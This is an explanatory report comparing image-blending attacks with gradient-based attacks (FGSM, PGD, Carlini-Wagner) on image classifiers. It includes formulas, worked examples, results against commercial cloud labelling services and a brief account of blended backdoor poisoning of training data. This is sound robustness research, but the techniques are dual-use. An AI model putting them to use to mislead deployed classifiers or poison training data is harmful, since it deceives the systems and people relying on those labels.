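# Blending attacks and gradient-based perturbations on image classifiers

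## Classifiers, attacks and the measures used to compare them

A blending attack makes an image classifier assign a wrong label by mixing a second image into the one being classified. A gradient-based attack does so by making many small pixel changes, which the attacker computes from the classifier's derivatives. Both produce adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered so that a machine mislabels them while people, ideally, still recognise what they show. Researchers have studied gradient-based attacks far more closely. No published experiment seems to compare plain two-image blends, over a range of strengths, with the standard gradient attacks on the same classifiers. A comparison therefore has to combine results from separate experiments, and it is reliable only to the extent that their conditions match.

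### What a classifier outputs and what an attack has to change

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, one per pixel in a greyscale picture and three per pixel (red, green, blue) in a colour one. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers mostly divide by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. From this list the classifier, usually a neural network, computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can have any size and sign. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

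$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. For a network with the usual training, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, read these numbers as the probability of each label given the image. The top label, the one the classifier reports, is the class with the highest score.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and a photograph of a dog produces logits of 4.0 for "dog", 2.5 for "cat" and 1.0 for "ship". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. An attack then alters the photograph so that the logits become 2.0, 1.5 and 2.4, and the probabilities become 0.323, 0.196 and 0.481. The top label is now "ship", even though its probability is below one half, because an attack only has to change which score is highest.

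*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the two possible goals of an attack. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier's label differs from the true one, and a targeted attack succeeds when the label is the one the attacker chose in advance. If the classifier labels an image of a dog "cat", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack aiming for "ship" has failed. The untargeted goal is easier in theory. However, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better in practice than one untargeted attempt, because many untargeted methods lower the correct label's score, while targeted methods raise a wrong label's score.

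An attacker who wants the classifier to label the dog photograph "ship" can lay a faint photograph of a ship over it. The dog photograph is the source image, the ship photograph is the target image, and the blend weight α is the ship photograph's share of the mix, from 0 (only the dog) to 1 (only the ship). The attacker can raise α step by step until the label changes. The crossing weight, α\*, is the smallest weight at which the classifier reports "ship". A viewer could in principle name what the attacker has added, such as a low-contrast hull, mast or horizon.

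The other approach needs no ship photograph. The attacker works out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the "ship" score, then changes it slightly in that direction. The resulting pattern usually looks like coloured static when magnified. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, produce a chosen label. The resulting pictures looked unaltered, but AlexNet classified them as "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the typical change per pixel value (the root of the mean squared change) was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness levels.

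Terminology varies across the field. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) uses "target image" for the clean picture under attack, which is the dog in the example.

Blended backdoors use the same mixing arithmetic as blending attacks, but they alter the training data. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) describes how the attacker mixes a trigger pattern into some of the training images and changes their labels, so that the trained model gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. The blending attacks in this report alter only the image given to a trained classifier.

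### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes the usual levels of attacker access, which are, from most to least, white-box, grey-box, black-box and no-box. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and so can compute derivatives. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker cannot see inside it. Some black-box attackers send images to the model and observe its outputs, which may be full probabilities or only the top label. Others build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that the same image also succeeds against the target model. A no-box attacker has no knowledge of the model or direct access to it, and in the strict case uses no model at all.

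An attack's place on this scale depends on the procedure rather than the resulting image. Mixing 30% of a ship photograph into a dog photograph without running a classifier is strictly a no-box attack. Finding the crossing weight for the same pair is a black-box attack because it requires queries, though the attacker only needs to see the top label. Computing a gradient-based perturbation requires white-box access or a substitute model.

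A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so more access should never make an attack weaker. Carlini and colleagues use this to check experiments. When an attack without gradients beats one with gradients, they suspect that the defence is hiding its gradients or that the gradient attack is badly set up. The same suspicion applies when a blend appears to beat a gradient attack under the same limits.

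### How large a change is

The usual way to limit an attacker is to cap the size of the change to the image. For example, if an attacker changes three pixel values from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.80, the differences are 0.03, −0.04 and 0.

- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the differences, add them up and take the root. Here it is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
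- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference regardless of sign, here 0.04.
- The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences, here 0.0025 / 3, or about 0.0008. It equals the square of the ℓ2 norm divided by the number of values.

Changing three pixels by 0.04 each, instead of just one, leaves the ℓ∞ norm at 0.04 but raises the ℓ2 norm from 0.04 to about 0.069. A cap on the ℓ∞ norm limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels the attacker can change. A cap on the ℓ2 norm limits the total change, which the attacker may concentrate in one part of the image. The cap is called the perturbation budget, ε.

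None of these numbers measures visibility. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) distorted one photograph of Einstein in several ways that all gave an MSE between 306 and 313 (on the 0–255 scale). The distortions included uniform brightening, heavy noise and blur, and the results range from nearly perfect to ruined. They vary this much because MSE, like every ℓp norm, does not depend on where the changed pixels lie or whether neighbouring pixels change in the same direction. Adding 20 levels to every pixel gives the same MSE as adding or subtracting 20 at random, but the two pictures look nothing alike. This matters here because a faint ship shifts whole patches of neighbouring pixels the same way, while a computed pattern generally does not.

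Lp distances can overstate or understate how much an image has changed to a human viewer. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) report in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that small rotations and shifts of CIFAR-10 thumbnails, which people barely notice, produced ℓ2 distances of at least 15.83 (the maximum is 55.43) and ℓ∞ distances of at least 0.87 (the maximum is 1). *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that deleting a few important edges can change what people see even though the distance is small.

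Sharif and colleagues tested this second direction on people. Separate groups sorted thumbnails into ten categories. One group saw the originals, another saw attacked versions that the researchers had kept as similar to the originals as they could, and a third saw versions at the same distance that the researchers had tried to make look different. At an ℓ2 distance of 6, participants correctly labelled 93% of the originals, 89% of the similar versions and 57% of the dissimilar ones. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, the figures were 91%, 79% and 36%. People can therefore recognise one altered image much less reliably than another at the same distance from the original. But both distances are well above the usual limits for these images (0.1 is about three times the common ℓ∞ limit), and the experiment does not show whether people can make as many errors at smaller distances.

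Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, present evidence against all the ℓp norms as measures of how visible a change is. They had viewers strengthen a change with the arrow keys until they could just notice it, and kept the data of the 42 who passed the attention checks. On a photograph of a cat, one change altered 288 red values scattered at random and another altered 288 red values around the eyes. Viewers typically noticed the scattered change at a strength of 62 levels and the change around the eyes at 37. Changes that alter the same number of values by the same amount have the same size under every ℓp norm, so no choice of p can account for this difference. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, also report that these norms do not correlate with human judgement.

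### Two scores meant to follow human vision

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images $x$ and $y$ window by window and multiplies three terms, one each for brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

Here μ is the average pixel value in the window, σ is the standard deviation, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and the C's are small constants that keep the fractions stable. Identical images score 1. The brightened Einstein picture has an SSIM of 0.987 and the noisy one 0.576, whereas MSE could not separate the two.

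SSIM can also misjudge similarity. Shifting the Einstein picture slightly to one side drops SSIM to about 0.40, below the noisy version, although the shifted picture looks fine. Pictures of different subjects can also score high. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, and 0.95 between a portrait and a copy with another person's face swapped in. Adding some noise to the originals gave lower scores, 0.77 and 0.87. This is a problem for judging blends, where the question is whether a second subject has become visible.

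LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how far apart their internal features are. A score of 0 means the images are identical, and higher scores mean they are less alike. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared LPIPS with people's ability to spot seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and found a correlation of 0.94 when AlexNet supplied the features. This is the closest agreement with human viewers of any measure discussed here. However, none of the seven attacks mixes in a second photograph, and close agreement on noise, recolouring and small warps may not hold for ghost images.

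Any distance measure based on a neural network also calls for caution, because gradient attacks are designed to disturb such networks. Sen and colleagues used a simpler score than LPIPS, the distance in one classifier's last hidden layer, to measure changes to a picture of a macaw at the point where viewers just noticed them. The median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a gradient attack, more than seven times as large, although viewers found the two equally noticeable.

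### Three datasets and their usual budgets

Most of the published results come from three collections of images.

| Dataset | Contents | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 8/255 (about 0.031) |
| ImageNet | colour photographs | varies, often resized to 224 × 224 | 150,528 at that size | 1,000 | 4/255 (about 0.016) |

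The running example could come from CIFAR-10, which has both a dog class and a ship class. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) calls the untargeted white-box attack at 8/255 the most common test. MNIST allows a budget about ten times larger because its digits are nearly pure white on black, so they remain distinguishable from the background after a shift of 0.3. This contrast also makes MNIST easy to defend, since rounding every pixel to black or white removes most changes of that size.

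An attack that stays within a budget in one norm can far exceed a budget in another. RobustBench, for example, uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, but changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74.

### Why a success rate needs its conditions

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that receive the label the attacker sought or, for an untargeted attack, any wrong label. This rate is almost meaningless without a budget. For example, a blend with α = 1 is a photograph of a ship, and any decent classifier will label it "ship". Carlini and colleagues note that an attack with no limit should always reach 100%, if only by replacing the picture with one from another class. They add that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. For unlimited attacks,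 they recommend reporting the distance the attacker needed instead of the success rate. The crossing weight of a blend is a measure of this kind.

The attack's goal affects its success rate just as much. If an attack only made a classifier guess at random among ten classes, its success rate would be 90% as an untargeted attack and 10% as a targeted one. On ImageNet's thousand classes, the rates would be 99.9% and 0.1%.

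An attack's success rate can depend on the attacker's access to the target network, as early MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues show. They crafted altered digits on a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which mislabelled 100% of them. A network with two layers of 200 units mislabelled 6.6% of the same digits. The first result is the success rate with white-box access to the target, and the second is the rate when the attacker has to use the smaller network as a substitute for the target.

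Papers also differ in which images they count when calculating an attack's success rate. Some count only those that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and others count them all. The CIFAR-10 network in the study by Sharif and colleagues correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images, so if all images were counted, an untargeted attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 12.7%.

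## Mixing two whole images pixel by pixel

The simplest blending attack takes a weighted average of the source image $s$ and the target image $t$ at every pixel:

$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha\,t$$

If a pixel value is 0.80 in the dog photograph and 0.20 in the ship photograph, a blend with α = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74. A weighted average of two values between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1, so every blend is a valid image. A gradient attack can push values outside this range, so it often has to clip them.

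### The size of a blend

Subtracting the source from the blend leaves the change that the attacker has made:

$$x(\alpha) - s = \alpha\,(t - s)$$

The blending weight α scales the change to the image without altering its pattern, so every norm of the change grows in proportion to α. Doubling α doubles the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances and quadruples the mean squared error.

The median ℓ2 distance between two natural photographs at 224 × 224 pixels is about 130 (the maximum possible is 388). The sizes below are for a pair at that median distance.

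| Change | ℓ2 norm | MSE (pixels 0–1) | MSE (pixels 0–255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, α = 0.023 | 3 | 0.00006 | 3.9 |
| 8/255 at every value | 12.2 | 0.00098 | 64 |
| Blend, α = 0.1 | 13 | 0.0011 | 73 |
| Blend, α = 0.23 | 30 | 0.0060 | 389 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 65 | 0.028 | 1,825 |
| Target image alone, α = 1 | 130 | 0.112 | 7,300 |

With an ℓ2 budget of 3, which is typical for gradient attacks at this image size, the attacker can mix in only about 2% of the ship. At that weight, rounding to whole brightness levels erases part of the blend, because values that differ by 21 levels or fewer between the two photographs do not change. With a budget of 30, the attacker can mix in about 23%. Wang and Bovik's distorted Einstein pictures, which have an MSE of about 310, correspond to a blend weight of about 21%.

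Changing every value by 8/255 has the same ℓ2 norm as a blend with α ≈ 0.09, but a blend that strong would exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Most pairs of photographs have at least one place where one is nearly black and the other nearly white, so the largest difference is close to 1 and the ℓ∞ norm of the blend is close to α. A budget of 8/255 then allows α ≈ 0.03, and the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows about 0.016. The MNIST budget of 0.3 allows a blend weight of 0.3. A gradient attack can use the whole ℓ∞ budget at every pixel, whereas a blend reaches the limit only where the two images differ most and stays far below it elsewhere.

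### Finding the crossing weight

In a linear classifier, the logits change in a straight line as α grows. In the earlier example, the "dog" logit on the dog photograph was 4.0 and the "ship" logit 1.0, a lead of 3.0. Suppose that on the ship photograph "ship" leads "dog" by 5.0. The lead of "dog" over "ship" in the blend is then 3 − 8α, which reaches zero at α = 0.375. In general,

$$\alpha^* = \frac{m_s}{m_s + m_t}$$

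where $m_s$ is the lead of the source label on the source image and $m_t$ is the lead of the target label on the target image. This assumes that no third class overtakes both. The label changes early if the classifier is barely sure of the source and very sure of the target, so an attacker with many ship photographs to choose from can lower α\* by picking the right one.

Starting from the ship and blending in the dog gives a crossing weight of 0.625, which is 1 − 0.375. The two weights add up to 1 for any classifier, as long as the label changes exactly once along the line between the images. Blending every pair of images in both directions would then give an average crossing weight of exactly 0.5, however robust the classifier is. The spread around that average is more informative, because an attacker who can choose the images will look for the pairs with the lowest weights.

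Real networks are not linear, so the attacker has to search for the α at which the label changes. Bisection is faster than raising α in small steps. The attacker queries the classifier at α = 0.5, keeps the half of the interval whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the interval to a width of about 0.001.

Bisection reliably finds α\* only if the line crosses the decision boundary once. If the label changes from "dog" to "ship", back to "dog" and then to "ship" again, bisection may find the later change to "ship" and overestimate α\*. Searching in small steps can also miss the first change if the label switches back before the next step. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, choose the step size using a bound on how fast the network's output can change, which they calculate from its weights. A black-box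 attacker does not have the weights and has to guess the step size.

### What classifiers report between two images

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed such lines through a 12-layer network that distinguishes ships from planes in CIFAR-10. For most pairs, both images lay far from the decision boundary and the line between them crossed it once. They also show lines with several crossings, which they picked by hand as atypical, and report, without giving a count, that these were more common among test images than among training images. The network was unusual in having only two classes, so no third label could appear along the way, and in taking 200 wavelet coefficients (numbers that summarise coarse and fine detail) instead of pixels. Its test accuracy was 84%.

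*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) examines an ImageNet network with a thousand classes, which gives a line many more labels to pass through. In one of the paper's illustrations, a straight line between two images with the same label crosses four other regions. In a targeted attack, the dog label may therefore disappear well before the ship label appears. An untargeted attack succeeds at the first label change, so its crossing weight can be lower than α\*.

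Mixing images of the same class shows how well a classifier tolerates mixing itself. Fawzi and colleagues drew random mixes of ImageNet images that shared a label. About 80% of two-image mixes kept the label, but mixes of five or more images usually lost it. If the straight line between two images left the region classified under their shared label, the researchers could bend it slightly to keep it inside, which worked for all 1,000 pairs they tried. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network, 89% of the lines between correctly classified ships were classified as "ship" from end to end. Testing a whole line is stricter than testing a single random mix, but this test is also easier to pass because there is only one competing class.

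Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, ran a harder test on six ImageNet networks. They mixed four images with the same label, using weights $(1-u)(1-v)$, $u(1-v)$, $(1-u)v$ and $uv$, where $u$ and $v$ each range from 0 to 1. When both are 0.5, each image contributes a quarter. A set of four passed only if the network gave that label to every mix on a grid of more than 16,000.

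| Network | Sets that passed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 38.6% |
| Swin-T | 41.5% |

The three newer designs did best, but each network had its own sets of images. A single failed mix also fails the whole set, and changing only the order of the same four images reversed the result for about one class in five. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, trained networks kept the label on about 82% of the sampled mixes, close to the 80% of Fawzi and colleagues. Untrained networks kept it on about 7%, after their scores were adjusted so that they did not put nearly everything in one class. Tolerance for same-class blends therefore seems to come mostly from training.

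The remaining fifth matters to an attacker because, if mixing two dogs sometimes produces a label other than "dog", some untargeted successes of dog-and-ship blends are not caused by the ship.

### Why blends need large changes

A linear classifier also shows why a blend usually has to change an image more than a gradient attack does. The shortest route to the boundary follows the negative gradient of the lead, the direction in which the lead falls fastest, while a blend has to move towards the target image. If θ is the angle between these two directions, the blend has to move 1/cos θ times as far to reach the boundary. With cos θ = 0.1, it needs ten times the ℓ2 distance and a hundred times the mean squared error.

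Real networks do not fit this picture exactly. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) shows that a straight line between two images in pixel space becomes a highly curved path in a network's internal features, so equal steps in α do not produce equal steps in the features the network uses to compute its scores. But Fawzi and colleagues measured something close to the angle on LeNet and NiN networks trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated the 200 directions, out of 3,072, in which the decision boundary curves most. Noise along these directions changed labels far more often than noise of the same size at right angles to them. The researchers then measured how much of the length of various changes lay within these sensitive directions.

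| Change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Squaring the LeNet figures gives the share of the squared error that lies in the most sensitive directions: 41% for the adversarial perturbation, 6% for noise and 1% for the difference between two images. Blending changes an image by α times such a difference, so at equal ℓ2 distance it disturbs these directions even less than random noise does. This is probably because photographs differ mostly in broad areas of light and dark, while the most sensitive directions look like small patches of stripes. Both networks are small and old by current standards. The image pairs were also random, so an attacker who chose the target image carefully could do better.

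### Averaging pixels or averaging learned codes

An attacker can also mix two images after a neural network, such as an autoencoder, has compressed them. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image into a shorter list of numbers (a code), and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. If the attacker averages the codes of a boot and a sandal and decodes the result, the picture may show one shoe with features of both, whereas averaging the pixels gives two overlapping shoes.

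Schneider and Apruzzese (2022), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two approaches on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Every method had the same ℓ2 budget, 25 on MNIST and 15 on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers measured these distances on enlarged and rescaled images, so the budgets are not comparable with the ℓ2 norms given earlier for ImageNet. For each pair, a binary search moved the image as far towards the target as the budget allowed. The search ignored the label, so it did not find a crossing weight. For a pixel blend, the weight can be computed directly, as the budget divided by the distance between the two images. The average distances in the paper imply α ≈ 0.67 on MNIST and α ≈ 0.42 on Fashion-MNIST.

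The attacked network, a VGG-11, correctly classified over 99% of ordinary MNIST images and over 90% of ordinary Fashion-MNIST images. Its accuracy fell on the mixed images, as shown below. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| What the attacker averaged | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 8% | 42% |
| Autoencoder codes, source simplified first | 21% | 53% |
| Autoencoder codes, target simplified first | 28% | 57% |
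| The classifier's own internal activations | 44% | 64% |

"Simplified" means that the researchers first rebuilt the image from the classifier's activations, which removes details that the classifier does not use.

Pixel averaging gave the best results on both datasets, and Schneider and Apruzzese attribute the gap to imperfect decoders. A decoded image differs from the original even before mixing, which uses up part of the perturbation budget. On MNIST, the pixel blends ended at an average distance of 12.4 from the target, compared with 24.4 for the blends of classifier activations, although both had moved about 24.7 from the source.

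The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks, because at α ≈ 0.67 the target digit makes up two thirds of the picture and a person might well name it too. The Fashion-MNIST result is more informative about the classifier, because the network was wrong on 58% of the blends even though the source still had the larger share. VGG-13 and ResNet-10 did about as badly on the same images, with accuracies of 44% and 41%. Making a pixel blend of fixed size doesn't involve a classifier, so the blend can't overfit to a particular network.

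The pixel blends had a different weakness, in that Schneider and Apruzzese could easily recognise both images in them, for example a shoe and a T-shirt, or a 2 and a 5. They consider such pictures inadequate for an attack that people will also inspect, since the mixing is obvious. Blends of codes ranged from slightly altered originals to convincing members of the target class, and some were unrecognisable. The researchers based these findings on their own judgement of example pictures, not on a test with viewers.

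### Separating the ship from the damage to the dog

A blend multiplies the dog photograph by 1 − α, which lowers its contrast, and adds a faint ship. If the label changes, either effect could be the cause, so blending the dog with a meaningless image provides a control.

Foolbox, a library of ready-made attacks, includes two such controls. One blends an image with uniform noise, whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere in the allowed range, until the classifier mislabels the image. By default it uses up to 1,000 random directions and 1,000 blending steps. The other reduces contrast by blending the image towards a flat colour, by default mid-grey. Blending with grey, noise or a ship weakens the dog equally, but grey adds no pattern, noise adds a meaningless one, and the ship image adds a ship.

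Suppose the classifier stops labelling the image "dog" at α = 0.3 when it is blended with the ship, at 0.6 with noise and at 0.8 with grey. Between 0.3 and 0.6, the ship's content must help change the label, since noise at the same α does not change it. If noise also changed the label at 0.3, the ship would have contributed no more than random texture could.

Blending in noise is a fair control for blending in a ship image only if the size of the change, the goal and the number of attempts match. The sizes are roughly similar at 224 × 224 pixels, where uniform noise lies about 112 in ℓ2 from a flat mid-grey image and further from a photograph with more contrast. Because noise will rarely produce the label "ship", the comparison has to use the first wrong label of any kind. An attacker who tries a thousand noise images should also get to try a thousand ship images. Even under these conditions,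 noise could work as well as ship images or better, because Fawzi and colleagues found that it overlapped more with the classifier's sensitive directions than differences between images did.

### Blends and gradient attacks on the same classifiers

No published study appears to make the full comparison, with success rates and SSIM over a range of blend weights, but some experiments cover parts of it.

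Blazek and Lin (2020), in *A neural network model of perception and reasoning*, come closest to using the same classifiers throughout. They compared two small networks of equal size on MNIST. One was trained by ordinary gradient descent, and the other, their own design, was built from many separately fitted linear classifiers. They blended test images towards an image of another class and towards white noise, and recorded the average pixel difference at the nearest label change. They also attacked both networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount ε according to the sign of the loss's derivative. An FGSM image has an average pixel difference of at most ε, so the blending and FGSM results could be reported on the same scale.

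With image blends, the label changed at about the same distance in Blazek and Lin's network as in the ordinary one. With noise blends, their network tolerated more noise before the label changed, and against FGSM it was several times as robust. The similar results on image blends are partly due to arithmetic. If the label changes only once along each line between two images, the average blend weight at the change stays near 0.5 for any network, so a good score against blends is weak evidence of resistance to gradient attacks. FGSM takes only one step and can fail if a network's derivatives are uninformative, so the new design's advantage may be smaller against stronger attacks. Blazek and Lin did not measure SSIM or run projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps while keeping the total change within a set limit.

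Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, blended a busy background image into 100 ImageNet photographs of cats and sent the results to the image-labelling services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They counted any top label other than "cat" as a success. They tried blend weights from 0.3 to 0.9, where the weight is the background's share of the blended image. The paper's α is the cat photograph's share, so an α of 0.2 is a blend weight of 0.8 here. The success rate rose with the blend weight, to nearly 100% at 0.8 to 0.9. The highest rates were 98% on three services and 100% on Microsoft's, although Microsoft's service had already mislabelled 42 of the 100 unaltered photographs.

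Goodman and Wei state that the cat remains visible to the naked eye even at a blend weight of 0.8, and show an example. But a picture that is 80% background arguably deserves a label that describes the background. They also measured image quality as PSNR, a rescaled form of mean squared error in which higher is better:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

The paper treats 20 to 40 decibels as the usual range. For two photographs at the median distance of 130, a blend weight of 0.8 gives about 11 decibels, and the attacker has to keep the weight below about 0.3 to stay above 20 decibels. The paper's background image may be closer to the cat images or further from them than this, but the weights at which the attack almost always worked probably give values well outside the usual range.

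Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, attacked the same four services with PGD, also using 100 ImageNet cats. Because the services' weights are not public, Goodman computed the perturbations on a substitute, a ResNet-152 with its last layer trained on the services' labels. A version of PGD that also disrupts the substitute's internal features succeeded on more than 90% of images, with a PSNR above 20 decibels at every step size tried. A blend with a similar success rate had a PSNR of about 11 decibels, which means more than seven times the mean squared error, but it required no substitute or gradients. Both papers also report SSIM, but for different attacks in separate experiments, and the services may have changed between them.

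### Training on mixed images

Defences also helped less against blends than against noise when Goodman and Wei tested them on their own network, which distinguished four kinds of animal. Training on rotated, cropped and grey versions of the images, combined with a noise filter, raised accuracy on images with salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) from 50% to 95%. On blended images, accuracy rose only from 25%, the rate expected from guessing, to 40%. A noise filter can remove isolated specks, but it has no basis for removing one of two overlapping photographs rather than the other.

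None of those training images were blends. Mixup training, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds them. It picks two images and a random weight λ, then mixes both the images and their labels in that proportion. A picture that is 70% dog and 30% ship gets the label "0.7 dog, 0.3 ship". A network that had learned this rule perfectly would predict the label of whichever image had more than half the weight, and never a third label.

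Mixup should therefore move individual crossing weights towards 0.5. Where each line has a single crossing, the weights already average 0.5 over both directions, so mixup cannot change that average, but it should remove the unusually low weights that an attacker looks for. Mixup is common in modern training recipes, so it may also explain part of the newer networks' lead in the tests by Swaminathan and Akgün, who offer no explanation for the order of the networks. The experiments described here do not compare the same network with and without mixup, so they cannot show how far α\* moves in practice. Even a crossing weight of 0.5 for every pair would not protect a classifier against gradient attacks, because mixup trains the network only on the lines between images, and a gradient-based perturbation leaves those lines.

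## Gradient perturbations and their results on standard datasets

A blend can only move an image towards a picture that the attacker already has, whereas a gradient attack can move it in any direction. Suppose the attacker wants the label T. The usual loss for that label is

$$L_T(x) = -\log p_T(x)$$

where $p_T$ is the softmax probability of T, so a higher probability means a lower loss. The gradient, $\nabla L_T(x)$, lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Backpropagation, which also supplies the derivatives for training, computes the whole list in one pass through the network and back.

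### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed FGSM as an untargeted attack, which raises the loss of the true label. The targeted form, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give it, lowers the loss of the target label instead:

$$x = s - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla L_T(s)\big)$$

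The sign function replaces each derivative with +1 or −1, so a pixel value moves by ε whether its derivative is large or small.

Take a toy classifier with two labels and a picture of three pixel values, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80. Let the gap between the "ship" and "dog" logits be

$$G(x) = 4x_1 - 6x_2 + 2x_3 - 2.7$$

For this picture the gap is −0.3, so the label is "dog". The gradient of the "ship" loss is (−2.30, 3.45, −1.15). With ε = 0.03, FGSM raises the first and third values and lowers the second, giving 0.53, 0.17 and 0.83. The gap is now 0.06, so the label changes to "ship".

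The three small changes added 0.03 × (4 + 6 + 2) = 0.36 to the gap. In general, if a linear classifier has $n$ inputs and its weights have an average size of $m$, the step changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the ℓ∞ norm stays at ε. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so the same ε would have 192 times the effect if the average weight stayed the same. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

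### Many steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM relies on the gradient at the source image, which may no longer be right after the step. PGD takes smaller steps of size η and computes a new gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k - \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla L_T(x_k)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π brings any value more than ε from the source back to the edge of the allowed range, and clips all values to between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.03, a value that started at 0.50 can go no higher than 0.53. An attacker usually starts from a random point within the allowed range, and may repeat the attack from several such points. For the untargeted form, the attacker uses the true label's loss and adds the step instead of subtracting it.

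PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget, because the loss of a neural network has many separate peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran untargeted PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to test how much this matters. The runs ended at different images, often far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand those attacks too. They acknowledge that their search could have missed an isolated, much higher peak.

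### The smallest change: the Carlini and Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD work within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner instead search for the smallest change δ that produces the target label. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,f(s+\delta), \qquad f(x) = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq T} z_i(x) - z_T(x),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where the $z$'s are the logits. The first term keeps the change small, and the second measures how far the target label trails its strongest rival. For the dog photograph with logits of 4.0 for "dog", 2.5 for "cat" and 1.0 for "ship", $f$ is 3.0. Once "ship" has 2.4 and "dog" 2.0, the difference is −0.4. With κ = 0, $f$ then stops at zero, and the attacker only has to shrink the change. A larger κ makes the attack continue until "ship" leads by that margin.

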